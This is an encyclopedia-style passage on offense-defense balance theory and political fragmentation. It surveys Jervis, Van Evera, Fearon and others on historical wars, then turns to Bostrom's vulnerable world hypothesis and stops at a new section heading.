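# The offense-defense balance and the danger of political fragmentation

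## What a divided world is, and what it means for attack or defense to have the advantage

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to carry out a given kind of attack compared with defending against it. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain why some periods saw more war than others, and people who worry about cyberattacks, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted it. Part of its appeal is that it seems to answer the question of whether a world of some two hundred independent states, with no government over them, is safe. A common view is that independent powers can live side by side if defending is easier than attacking, but that sooner or later they cannot if attacking is easier.

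Political fragmentation means the division of the world among independent powers with no common authority able to compel them. International relations scholars usually call this anarchy, meaning the lack of a ruler rather than disorder. A fragmented world is multipolar when several powers are each strong enough that none can dictate to the rest. The other extreme is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A democratic world government and a global tyranny would both be singletons.

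People who value fragmentation usually argue that it limits the harm a bad government can do. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, Huguenots could move to London, Amsterdam or Berlin. Under a single world authority, they would have had nowhere to go. The chance that subjects will leave also restrains rulers who want to keep their taxpayers. Some historians credit rivalry between courts and cities with speeding up invention. In a fragmented world, a coup or a ruinous policy also takes hold in one state at a time, while the others carry on and can learn from it.

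The political scientist Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the lack of an international sovereign permits wars and also keeps governments that are content with what they have from reaching goals they share, because nobody can enforce agreements between them. Such governments spend heavily on arming against each other, and the more of them there are, the more of them may hold dangerous weapons. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on the competition to build AI that could match people across most mental work, addresses both problems, asking whether the race between the United States and China is itself the main danger and whether such AI would mostly "democratize destructive capabilities".

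### The cost of attacking and the gain from striking first

Jervis wrote that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and that defense has the advantage when it is easier to protect and hold than to advance and take. Later writers generally start from this definition. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, ranked Jervis's article among the most influential on international relations of the previous 25 years.

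He then split the matter into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar that its opponent spends on forces for attack. He thought the answer is the main factor in whether there will be an arms race. The second is whether, with the forces that both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow. This matters in a crisis because, if the side that strikes first gains a great deal, a government that expects war has a reason to start it and knows that its opponent has the same reason.

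Jervis noted that a cost advantage for the attacker and an advantage from striking first often go together, but they need not. Consider two countries that each keep nuclear missiles on submarines. Neither can shield its cities, so attack has a large cost advantage over defense, but neither country gains by firing first, because the other's submarines would survive and fire back. Now consider a country with strong border forts and a fleet of bombers that stand unprotected on their airfields. Invading it is expensive, but its generals have a strong reason to launch the bombers before the enemy destroys them on the ground. A single measure that combined cost with timing would obscure the difference between these cases. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), therefore kept only cost in their definition of the balance, which is the cost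 of the forces the attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They treat first-strike advantage as a separate concept, as do Garfinkel and Dafoe in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019).

Garfinkel and Dafoe quote a worked example that Sean Lynn-Jones, an editor of the journal *International Security*, gave in 1995. Suppose a state must invest $3 million in military capabilities to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million and stays on the defensive. The balance is then 3:1, or a cost ratio of three. Any ratio above one makes a conflict defense-dominant. If $1 million of attack could beat $2 million of defense, the ratio would be one half, and the conflict would be offense-dominant. (Readers who turn to Garfinkel and Dafoe will find the fraction the other way up, so that a larger number means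 an easier attack.)

A ratio of three means that an attacker needs three times the defender's budget. This doesn't make every defender safe, because some states have neighbors ten times as rich. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the ratio need not stay constant as both sides spend more, so beating a $2 million defense may take more or less than $6 million. They also point out that the example treats success as all or nothing, which fits the capture of a province better than a cyberattack that disables half of a power grid.

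Speaking of "the" balance is also difficult because the ratio can differ with an attack's objective, its method, and the particular people on each side. A country may be nearly impossible to invade but easy to hack. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) urged his colleagues to stop searching for one agreed balance and accept that they had several theories. The essay *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1* treats belief in a single balance as the most important misconception in the debate over AI and biotechnology.

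### Two states that want only safety

War can start without an aggressor. Suppose the governments of two neighboring countries, North and South, want only to keep what they have. North is uneasy about the future and buys tanks. South can't be sure what the tanks are for, and even if it trusts North's present ministers, others will replace them. So South buys tanks too. North now sees a neighbor arming on its border, as it had feared, and both countries have spent money without becoming safer.

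This is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Jervis remarked that private life mostly lacks this problem, since people can put bars on their windows without making their neighbors less safe. His historical example is Britain, which needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts and seize merchant ships. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, British ministers objected that its only possible use was against Britain. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but says the British forgot that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to their own navy.

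How severe the dilemma is depends on the cost ratio. If the ratio is three and North buys $3 million of forces that it could use to attack, South can restore its safety with $1 million. North can answer that with a third of a million, and the rounds shrink so quickly that the whole race totals $4.5 million. If the ratio is one half, South has to answer North's $3 million with $6 million, North answers with $12 million, and the spending keeps doubling until it ends in bankruptcy or war. Jervis argued, without using these figures, that when defense has the advantage, each reaction is smaller than the move that provoked it, so the arms race dies down.

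He expected an advantage for offense to have other effects too. Governments that think the next war will be short and decisive cannot wait for clear evidence of hostile plans before they arm. They also have to recruit allies in peacetime, because there will be no time once the fighting starts. When wars are frequent, statesmen learn to read ambiguous acts as hostile, so more pairs of peaceable states arm against each other by mistake.

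### Jervis's four worlds

The other half of Jervis's scheme, besides cost, is whether an observer can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones. Forts are clearly defensive because they can't advance into enemy territory. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which hampered both armies invading Russia and Russian armies invading its neighbors. Defenses like these let a state protect itself without frightening others, and a state that buys something else signals that it plans to attack. But many weapons are hard to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield, even though such missiles look purely defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range.

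Crossing the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceable states must arm and act like aggressors. | The security dilemma persists, but states can find ways to be safe together. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceable states get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceable states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

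Jervis thought that most of history falls in the upper right. Forts and natural obstacles usually make attack harder than defense, but states also rely on armies and mobile guns, which can be used to attack. His only example for the lower left was hypothetical, a nuclear standoff in which both sides rely on missile submarines and both have become good at hunting them. A government could then show its peaceful intentions by not building anti-submarine forces. It would find this hard, since few governments want to depend entirely on an enemy's fear of retaliation.

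Before 1914, Europe's leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and believed that the attacker would win again. They therefore behaved as people do in the doubly dangerous world, racing to arm and, once war seemed likely, racing to mobilize. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that Europe would have been in the doubly stable world if its decision makers had understood their own technology. He did not claim that this would have ruled out war, but it would have removed the hurry. The case shows that leaders' beliefs about the balance can matter as much as the actual balance, and that the two can differ for decades.

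### Stopping an attack, punishing it, recovering from it

So far "defense" has meant the ability to stop an attack. A threatened state has at least two other ways to survive. Deterrence prevents an attack by threatening punishment. For example, a state that cannot stop incoming missiles may still deter their launch if it can destroy the attacker's cities in return. Resilience is the capacity to absorb an attack and recover.

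Nuclear weapons show the difference between defense and deterrence. No state can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, so the cost ratio for that kind of attack is far below one. Jervis nevertheless judged the Cold War equivalent to a world in which defense has the advantage, calling it "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence". He reached this conclusion even though, by the reasoning about North and South, such a low ratio should have led to an unlimited arms race and a constant incentive to strike. Both superpowers could have a secure second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate after absorbing the worst attack an enemy can make, and neither then gained by striking first. Deterring a direct attack was also cheap. By Jervis's figures, the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on it in 1978.

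When states rely on deterrence, a defense can also help an attacker. A state with a shield over its cities could attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals would have good reason to regard the shield as an offensive weapon. The threat of punishment also works only on an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose. Governments fit that description much better than anonymous hackers or sects that hope for the end of the world.

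Resilience gets less attention, though Jervis considered it one of the main reasons international life is not worse. States are harder to destroy than people. A state that can survive any surprise attack has a margin for error, so it can wait to see what a suspicious neighbor does next. Jervis contrasted Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with a stable political order, could let small wars and foreign revolutions pass. Austria had strong powers on every side and feared that revolt abroad would spread to its own subjects, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' affairs. But this safety can also tempt a powerful state to bully others, because it has less to fear from a quarrel.

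The cost ratio does not include deterrence or resilience. Someone who counts only the ability to stop attacks will therefore think the world more dangerous than someone who also counts the threat of retaliation or the ability to rebuild. Much of the disagreement over fragmentation comes from this difference in what people count.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

According to Lynn-Jones, offense-defense theory generally predicts that war is more likely when offense has the advantage than when defense does. This prediction is only about likelihood, so it leaves room for other causes of war. The claim that political fragmentation is dangerous is often stronger than this.

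On the strongest version of this view, the offense-defense balance alone decides whether political fragmentation is dangerous. Any number of independent powers could quarrel safely if defense had the advantage, but no treaty or habit of restraint would save them for long if offense had it. Nobody would then need to unify the world if engineers could make it defense-dominant. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* offers a cautious version of this hope, suggesting that if defensive uses of AI could decisively tip the balance in key domains, the world might rely less on global agreements that are hard to reach, such as a pause in AI development.

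Jervis comes closest to the strong form when he says that a large enough advantage for defense would make aggression next to impossible and international anarchy "relatively unimportant", provided that the states are of roughly equal size. His account of 1914 also counts against the strong form, since defense had an enormous advantage and the war came anyway. Anyone defending the strong form has to say that the perceived balance is decisive, which makes the claim partly about psychology.

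The weak form is only the claim that the balance matters more than the number of powers. It is consistent with the outbreak of war in 1914, because beliefs, geography and the character of governments can matter too. It is harder to test, since the balance and the number of powers do not vary independently. Jervis expected an advantage for offense to push states into two fixed camps, and he thought the effects of anarchy would be much stronger in a world of small states than in a world of large ones. To defend the weak form, one would have to show that splitting power among more states adds less danger than making it easier for existing states to attack.

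## The view that a divided world is dangerous when attack is easy

In a world without a common authority, a state that its neighbors can easily conquer has only its own forces and whatever allies it can find to protect it. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, made the fullest case that easy conquest makes war far more likely, and listed ten ways in which it does so.

Van Evera uses "offense dominant" loosely, for periods when conquest is easier than usual, because he thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense. He is mostly comparing periods when an attacker needs, say, three times the defender's forces with periods when it needs only one and a half times as many. Both cost ratios are above one, so neither period is offense-dominant in the strict sense, but he thinks the difference between them matters a great deal.

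### How easy conquest leads to war

The simplest way that easy conquest leads to war is by tempting governments to attack. Even aggressive rulers are deterred when conquest is hard, because they risk failing with heavy losses. Van Evera expects even fairly benign governments to attack when conquest is easy, since attackers then lose less, succeed more often and leave their victims less able to retaliate.

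Frightened governments may expand too. A state whose borders are hard to defend wants better ones, so it covets the high ground or the coalfield on the other side. Van Evera traces this to how much each conquest helps a state make the next. If taking one province makes the next much easier to take, a small gain can lead to dominating a continent, and a small loss can be fatal. Governments then compete for every asset and fiercely resist each other's gains. Each also has to plan for neighbors under the same pressure.

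Easy conquest also raises the value of moving first. Suppose one army is twice the size of another, and a surprise attack by the smaller one could reverse that ratio. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, neither side can conquer the other before or after the surprise attack. If an attacker needs only one and a half times, the surprise attack turns the smaller side from the likely victim into the likely conqueror. In a crisis, each government then has a reason to preempt, that is, to attack before the other does. The cost ratio and first-strike advantage are separate, but a low cost ratio can make a first strike more rewarding.

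The same arithmetic applies when the proportion changes slowly, through economic growth or an arms program. A government that expects to go from a two-to-one advantage to a two-to-one disadvantage over a decade may start a preventive war while it can still win. If conquest were hard, it could accept its decline because it could still defend itself afterwards.

Governments also keep more secrets when a leak could lead to their destruction. Secrecy leads opponents to underestimate each other, and it can hide preparations for a surprise attack. It also makes arms control harder to verify when small violations would matter more. Van Evera therefore expects governments to negotiate less and to rely more on the fait accompli, a sudden move from which they cannot retreat without losing face.

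Van Evera thinks easy conquest tends to reinforce itself, because states buy the forces that work best and cannot safely abandon even reckless allies. He concedes that easy conquest can also work against an aggressor, since governments that fear they will be next hurry to help the victim, while governments that trust in their defenses may let the aggressor take its victims one at a time. He judges this effect too weak to offset the others.

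In its strongest form, the argument is that independent states have no common authority to protect them, so their security depends on conquest being hard. Colorado does not plan to seize mountain passes from Utah, however lightly Utah guards them, because federal courts and a federal army would enforce the border. Independent states can do without such a guarantee when conquest is hard, but when it is easy, even states that want to be left alone have reasons to arm, expand and strike first.

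### A balance that includes geography and alliances

Van Evera counts military doctrine, troop placement, geography and type of government as part of the balance, along with weapons. Stalin, for example, shifted the balance toward offense between 1939 and 1941 by moving most of the Red Army out of strong defensive positions and into territory he had just seized. This made it easier for the Soviet Union to attack Germany, and much easier for Germany to attack the Soviet Union. Oceans, mountains and long distances favor defense. Popular governments have also favored defense in recent times, because they can arm their citizens for guerrilla resistance. Van Evera thinks they favored offense before about 1800, when their main military advantage was that they could send large armies far from home without mass desertion.

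He also includes diplomacy. A defensive alliance adds forces to the defender's side. So does a neutral power that joins whichever coalition is weaker, as Britain long did in Europe. By this measure, conquest can become easier without any change in weapons, for example if Britain loses interest in the continent.

Counting diplomacy as part of the offense-defense balance is practically appealing because governments can choose their alliances far more easily than they can change the number of great powers. But it makes the theory less informative. Fearon, criticizing Van Evera's earlier dissertation, objected that if the balance includes "defensive diplomacy," the theory is close to the claim that war is less likely when states act to avoid it. He also asked why states form effective alliances at some times and not others. If a new weapon frightens them into cooperating, it has both made attack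 easier and strengthened the defending coalition.

Van Evera concluded that the perceived offense-defense balance has even larger effects than the actual one. By his account, great powers are seldom as insecure as they believe. Since 1789 none has permanently lost its sovereignty, and unprovoked attackers have temporarily overrun only one, France, in 1870–71 and 1940. In six other cases, the great power that was overrun had provoked its attackers, usually through aggressive policies it had adopted for its own safety.

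Van Evera's main example is the mistaken faith in attack before 1914, which he calls the "cult of the offensive" and which Jervis had also described. He traces it to military staffs across Europe, who persuaded ministers and the public. France and Russia both adopted highly offensive war plans in 1913 and 1914. General Joffre argued for a larger French standing army because he expected the war to be decided before the reservists could arrive, three to four weeks after it began.

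Van Evera finds nine of his ten effects in these years, all except the failure to negotiate. Germany and Austria instigated the crisis of July 1914 as a fait accompli, partly because they feared that a land arms race would soon leave them weaker. Secret military plans led statesmen to blunder, and Russia and France mobilized preemptively.

### Several powers and their allies

Kenneth Waltz, the theorist whose work set the terms for this debate, argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. He thought states in a multipolar world tend to make one of two opposite mistakes, which scholars call chain-ganging and buck-passing. In chain-ganging, states tie themselves to reckless allies they cannot do without, as they did before the First World War. In buck-passing, each state leaves it to another to stop a rising aggressor, as happened before the Second.

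Waltz's theory does not predict whether states will rush into an ally's war or leave others to stop an aggressor. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, argued that this depends on the perceived offense-defense balance. If conquest looks quick, an ally may collapse within weeks, so its partners have to join the fighting at once, whatever started it. If conquest looks slow, its partners do better to wait, because the ally can probably hold out alone and even a victorious aggressor will come out exhausted. Two superpowers have less reason to make either mistake, because neither depends on allies for its survival and neither has another great power that could stop an aggressor in its place.

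Their account of 1914 starts with the elder Moltke, a German chief of staff who had favored a limited attack on Russia while German troops held defensive positions against France. This might have confined a war to eastern Europe. Schlieffen, who later held the same post, believed that the French would break through those positions, so he planned to defeat France first. Under his plan, any war over the Balkans would immediately become a general one.

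France gave Russia only tepid support in a Balkan crisis in 1909. By 1912, the French government feared losing Russian help more than it feared being dragged into Russia's quarrels, and its leader, Poincaré, told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did. Russian staff officers at first thought a hasty offensive would be ruinous, but they changed their minds as they came to expect that the war in the west would be decided quickly. In August 1914, Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilized and lost a force of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain, protected by the Channel, made the most limited commitment and at first sent only about four divisions.

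In the 1930s the great powers expected another war like the trench fighting of 1914–18. Stalin thought France and Britain could hold out for a long time without him, and said in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not pull other countries' chestnuts out of the fire. Hitler could meanwhile take isolated victims one after another, including Czechoslovakia with its 34 divisions and large arms works. According to Khrushchev's later account, the collapse of France in 1940 surprised Stalin. Christensen and Snyder think that if Stalin had known Germany could conquer France in a month, he would probably have attacked at once, as the tsar's army did in 1914.

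Faith in defense helped Hitler because it made his opponents slow to combine against him, which complicates the simple claim that a divided world is safe when leaders think defense is easy. One reply is that the faith of Hitler's opponents was mistaken. If France could have held out, Stalin's decision to wait would have been sound and the German offensive would have failed. Van Evera doubted that the 1930s would have been safer if every government had believed in attack. Other governments would have resisted Hitler harder, but he thought an earlier crisis, such as the German move into the Rhineland, would probably have started the war instead.

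Christensen and Snyder's explanation fits both wars, but they devised it to explain them. They do answer some rival explanations. Ideological distrust between France and the Soviet Union cannot be the whole reason they failed to combine, because republican France and autocratic Russia had formed a tight alliance before 1914. The lack of a common border between Germany and the Soviet Union can't be the whole reason either, since Stalin still stood aside after he gained one in September 1939. Leaders may also have avoided firm alliances because they blamed such alliances for the last war, and this is harder to rule out. Christensen and Snyder found little evidence for it, but say it was not a major focus of their research.

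### A change in the number of powers

The weak form of the claim about fragmentation is that the offense-defense balance matters more than the number of powers. An ideal test would be a period in which only one of the two changed. Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, thought he had found such a period in sixteenth-century Europe.

Waltz drew his evidence from the multipolar periods before the two world wars and from the bipolar Cold War. Hopf objected that three periods were too few and that Waltz had not considered other explanations for their different levels of war. He studied the years from 1495 to 1559, when Europe went from several leading powers to two. In 1519 King Charles of Spain was elected Holy Roman emperor. According to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, his election challenged the French position and led to the long wars between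 his Habsburg dynasty and the Valois kings of France. Hopf compared the years before 1521 with the years after.

Hopf found about as much instability in the later years as in the earlier ones, although they should have been calmer if Waltz was right. He concluded that the offense-defense balance, rather than the number of powers, explained the instability. His version of the balance has three parts: the technical military balance, how easily rulers could turn conquered resources into further power, and what statesmen believed about strategy. By his reckoning, both the balance and the frequency of war changed little between the two periods.

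This is better evidence against Waltz than for the balance as a cause of war. An unchanging balance could explain an unchanging amount of war, but so could anything else that stayed the same. Rulers pursued dynastic claims in both periods, for instance, and the comparison supports that explanation equally well. Fearon likewise remarked that Hopf's data at best fail to reject the hypothesis. To support it, Hopf would have needed a change in the balance followed by a change in the amount of war.

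The balance also may not have been constant. Fearon cites the military historian Michael Howard, who argued that firearms had helped give defense a robust advantage by 1525. If Howard was right, the technical part of the balance moved toward defense just as the number of powers fell, yet war did not become noticeably rarer. That would count against both theories. Hopf could reply that his measure also includes rulers' beliefs and the value of conquered resources, which may have kept the overall balance constant.

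Manus Midlarsky offered another explanation in *Polarity and International Stability* (Midlarsky and Hopf 1993), a published exchange with Hopf. He proposed that the relationship between war and the number of powers depends on the scarcity of the resources states want. Scarcity could explain why multipolarity went with more conflict in the early seventeenth and early twentieth centuries, while the number of powers made little difference in Hopf's period. Hopf answered that the idea needed further development but might be compatible with his own. The two ideas overlap, since Hopf's definition of the offense-defense balance already includes the usefulness of conquered resources.

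The exchange describes sixteenth-century Europe as "only marginally more stable" after the shift to two powers, which is a small improvement rather than no change. That is evidence against a large effect of polarity, but it is consistent with a modest one, particularly if some other change was making war more likely at the same time.

### Europe, China and the United States

Van Evera tested his theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States. For Europe, he rated whether military and diplomatic conditions in each period favored aggressors or defenders, and which side leaders believed they favored. He then compared the ratings with the amount of war among great powers. The ratings are his own estimates from historical accounts.

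| Period | Actual balance | Perceived balance | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Favors aggressors | Favors aggressors | High |
| 1815–56 | Favors defenders | Favors defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Favors aggressors | Favors aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Favors defenders | Favors defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Favors defenders | Favors aggressors | High |
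| 1919–45 | Favors aggressors | Favors aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Favors defenders | Favors defenders | Low |

Van Evera says that war correlates loosely with the actual offense-defense balance and very tightly with the perceived one. His ratings of the two differ only for 1890–1918, so his conclusion that beliefs matter more than reality depends heavily on the First World War. Fearon had already complained that this war was both the main source of the theory's hypotheses and the main test of them.

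He had also complained that Van Evera's earlier version relied almost entirely on British and German diplomacy. The published ratings rely on it less. On military conditions alone, Van Evera still rates 1792–1815 and 1919–45 as favorable to aggressors, and both periods had a great deal of war. But the single rating for 1919–45 hides a change within the period. In Van Evera's account, defense kept its military advantage until the late 1930s, when the Germans combined tanks and infantry in a new way.

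Van Evera also compares countries. Prussia, later Germany, had the most exposed borders and the most tempting opportunities, and by his count it started the most major wars. Britain and the United States, protected by water, joined several European wars but started none, except that Britain was partly responsible for the Crimean War. Fearon reaches the opposite conclusion by counting all interstate wars since 1815, including colonial ones. France fought in 22 and Britain and Russia in 19 each, while Germany fought in fewer than half as many. He suggests that Britain was free to fight on the edges of its empire because nobody was likely to invade it at home. So whether secure states look peaceful depends on whether one counts wars started against other great powers or all wars fought.

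Van Evera looked at China from 722 to 221 BCE. Before about 550 BCE, feudal states fought limited wars by a code that forbade killing the enemy's wounded. The states then replaced chariots with mass infantry, introduced conscription and acquired better siege engines. Casualties rose into the hundreds of thousands, and victors massacred their prisoners. The number of independent states fell from two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth, and one of the survivors conquered the rest in nine years.

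The timing fits, but Van Evera himself calls this a weak test, because historians know too little about ancient Chinese society to rule out other causes. He also treats the falling number of states as a measure of the growing power of attack, which is reasonable because easy conquest should eliminate states. But this means the number of states changed along with the offense-defense balance, so the case cannot show which of the two made the wars worse.

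The United States has had oceans on two sides and no great power nearby for most of its history. Van Evera counts three wars with other great powers in its first two hundred years, against an average of five for Britain, France, Russia and Germany. The difference is small but fits his theory. He concedes that democracy, or having fewer neighbors to quarrel with, could explain it just as well. He considers only the European test fairly strong, because he knows of no rival theory that explains the overall pattern of war and peace since 1789.

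### Wars before and after Napoleon

Fearon extended the record back to 1648 and measured the balance differently. He thought it was virtually impossible to add up the effects of rifles, railroads, fortresses and doctrines across a whole continent, so he inferred the balance from the wars themselves. He reasoned that defense has the advantage if wars between roughly equal opponents tend to be long contests of attrition, and that offense has it if they tend to be short and end in decisive battles.

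He used Jack Levy's data on great-power wars to compare 1648–1789 with 1815–1913, leaving out the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars and everything from 1914 on. He chose these periods because contemporaries thought both Napoleon's wars and the First World War had overturned what they knew about attack and defense.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
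| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Average great-power battle deaths in those wars | 152,070 | 38,620 |

Fearon argues that attack was harder before the French Revolution, but that wars were more frequent and usually bloodier. Other evidence supports his view that attack was harder then. An invader who bypassed a fortress left his supply lines exposed, and a siege could take most of a campaign. Generals could not let their soldiers forage freely because too many would desert. Frederick the Great wrote that the most a prince could now expect to gain was a small frontier city, or some territory that would not pay the interest on the cost of taking it. Napoleon's mass armies, and later better roads and railroads, made it possible to defeat a great power within weeks.

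Two other facts in Fearon's study favor the usual theory. Of the 67 interstate wars since 1815, 59 were between states that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them, and distance makes attack harder. The spread of nuclear weapons, which make conquest of a great power nearly impossible, has also coincided with peace among the great powers. Neither fact is decisive, because neighbors also have more to quarrel about, and in Levy's data great powers had been fighting each other less and less since 1495, long before nuclear weapons existed.

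Wars between great powers became rarer when conquest became easier, and Fearon proposed that this was because easy conquest also makes war riskier. A king can lose a war and give up only a few towns when attack is hard, but the enemy army may reach his capital when attack is easy. A cautious ruler may then accept a settlement that he would otherwise have rejected.

In a numerical example from Fearon, two states divide a region, and each values its share at the square root of that share. So a state cares more about an extra tenth of the region when it has almost nothing than when it has almost everything.

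Suppose first that each state has an equal chance of winning the whole region in a war or losing all of it. War then has an expected value of 0.5 to each state, the same as holding a quarter of the region for certain (the square root of 0.25 is 0.5). So both states prefer peace to attacking under any division that leaves each with more than 25 percent.

If a different technology makes victory, defeat, and a stalemate with an even split equally likely, the expected value of war rises to about 0.57, equivalent to holding 32 percent for certain. Both states then prefer peace only if each has between 32 and 68 percent. The decisive technology leaves a wider range of acceptable settlements, and Fearon conjectures that a wider range makes war less likely.

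The argument doesn't establish that easy conquest brings peace on balance. The same technologies can increase the reward for striking first, and short wars may do less damage. Both effects narrow the range of settlements again. Fearon claims that there are effects in both directions and that earlier writers had neglected one of them. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, also questions whether a greater offensive advantage always leaves states worse off, and presents a formal model in which an intermediate advantage is worse for them than the highest.

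The fate of the losers supports Fearon. From 1648 until the French Revolution, no monarch of a major power lost his throne to an enemy or a revolt after a war. From then on, defeat regularly brought occupation, serious unrest or the fall of the government. In a study Fearon cites of wars from 1815 to 1975, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that in 18.8 percent of cases a government at war lost power violently during the war or within three years of its end. This was about twice the rate for a random sample of states not at war. For governments that lost a war they had started, the figure was 44 percent.

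Other figures suggest that leaders did become choosier about which wars to start. Great powers won slightly more than half of the wars they started before 1800, and 73.6 percent of those they started in the nineteenth century. This complicates Fearon's measure, because leaders who attacked only when they expected an easy win would have fought short wars even if the difficulty of conquering an equal opponent had not changed. Comparing only wars between great powers reduces the problem, but leaves just four wars after 1815.

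Fearon also notes that the French Revolution changed what kings had to justify to their subjects, which made defeat more dangerous for them at home. He thinks this change and the new armies worked together. Because both came at about the same time, his comparison can't show how much each contributed to the peace.

Van Evera responded to an earlier version of Fearon's paper in a footnote. He called the logic apparently sound, but said that history offers very few examples of policymakers who argued for caution because conquest was easy. The objection is serious, although leaders may act cautiously for that reason without recording it. Fearon points out that no major war broke out in Europe in the 24 years from 1890 to 1914, when belief in the offensive was supposedly at its height. He takes this as a sign that fear of losing everything restrained governments, at least until a crisis made striking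 first seem urgent.

### Few wars and disputed ratings

Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, reports an average of about one great-power war per decade over the last five centuries. That is about fifty wars, many of them connected. Prussia's victory over Austria in 1866, for example, helped bring about its war with France four years later. With so few cases, a different rating for one or two periods can change the result.

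Fearon and Van Evera agree that the decades after 1815 were peaceful. Van Evera rates them as favorable to defense because governments had given up mass armies and Britain was ready to oppose any aggressor. Fearon answers that rulers still knew how to raise a mass army, and that an attacker who raised one would have had a large advantage over neighbors with small forces. Whether the peace supports or contradicts Van Evera's theory therefore depends on whose rating is used.

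Fearon and Van Evera disagree partly because they compare different periods. Fearon finds fewer great-power wars in the nineteenth century than in the previous century and a half, and this longer comparison favors Fearon's view. But all four of the nineteenth-century wars fell between 1853 and 1871, and their timing favors Van Evera. Three came after 1856, in the only part of the century that Van Evera rates as favorable to aggressors, when Britain had withdrawn from continental affairs and Russia had lost interest in preserving the order to its west. Fearon could accept that timing and still argue that it shows the value of allies who are willing to fight and has little to do with the technology of attack.

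Governments may also not fight for the reasons the theory supposes. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow compiled a data set of wars since 1648 and found that rising and leading powers rarely fought mainly for security or material interest. They fought far more often for standing, meaning their rank among other states. This weakens the arguments that easy attack leads to war through fear. It weakens the argument from temptation less, because a ruler who wants glory will also find war more attractive when attack is easy.

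The historical record gives fairly good reason to think that a mistaken belief in quick conquest made the crisis of 1914 more dangerous. It gives much weaker support to the general claim that war becomes more likely whenever weapons make attack easier. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021), Blagden still treated it as an open question whether a meaningful offense-defense balance substantially affects the likelihood and severity of war.

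The effect of the offense-defense balance is even harder to separate from the effect of the number of powers. After 1945 the number of leading states fell from several to two, and Van Evera dates a large shift toward defense to the same years. The result was the longest peace among great powers in five hundred years. Both the theory that two powers are more stable than several and the theory that war is less likely when defense is easier predict this peace.

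## The view that some technologies make a divided world unsurvivable

Civilization survived all the wars that Fearon and Van Evera compared. But Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a future technology might make mass destruction so easy, or so tempting, that civilization would almost certainly not survive in a world of independent states.

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

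Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which he asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb could have been made with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

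Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and that would have spread the idea. If President Roosevelt had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently. The government could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some.

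Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone who hoards bomb materials. In his pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb. The danger then returns whenever people relearn how to make glass and electric current.

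In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that energy is not what makes real bombs expensive. The energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 as electricity, while by his reckoning the United States built one type of thermonuclear bomb for about $8,000 per kiloton, including research and testing. Such weapons have stayed rare because the fissile material is difficult to make, and nobody before the 1930s could have known that it would be.

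### Bostrom's definition

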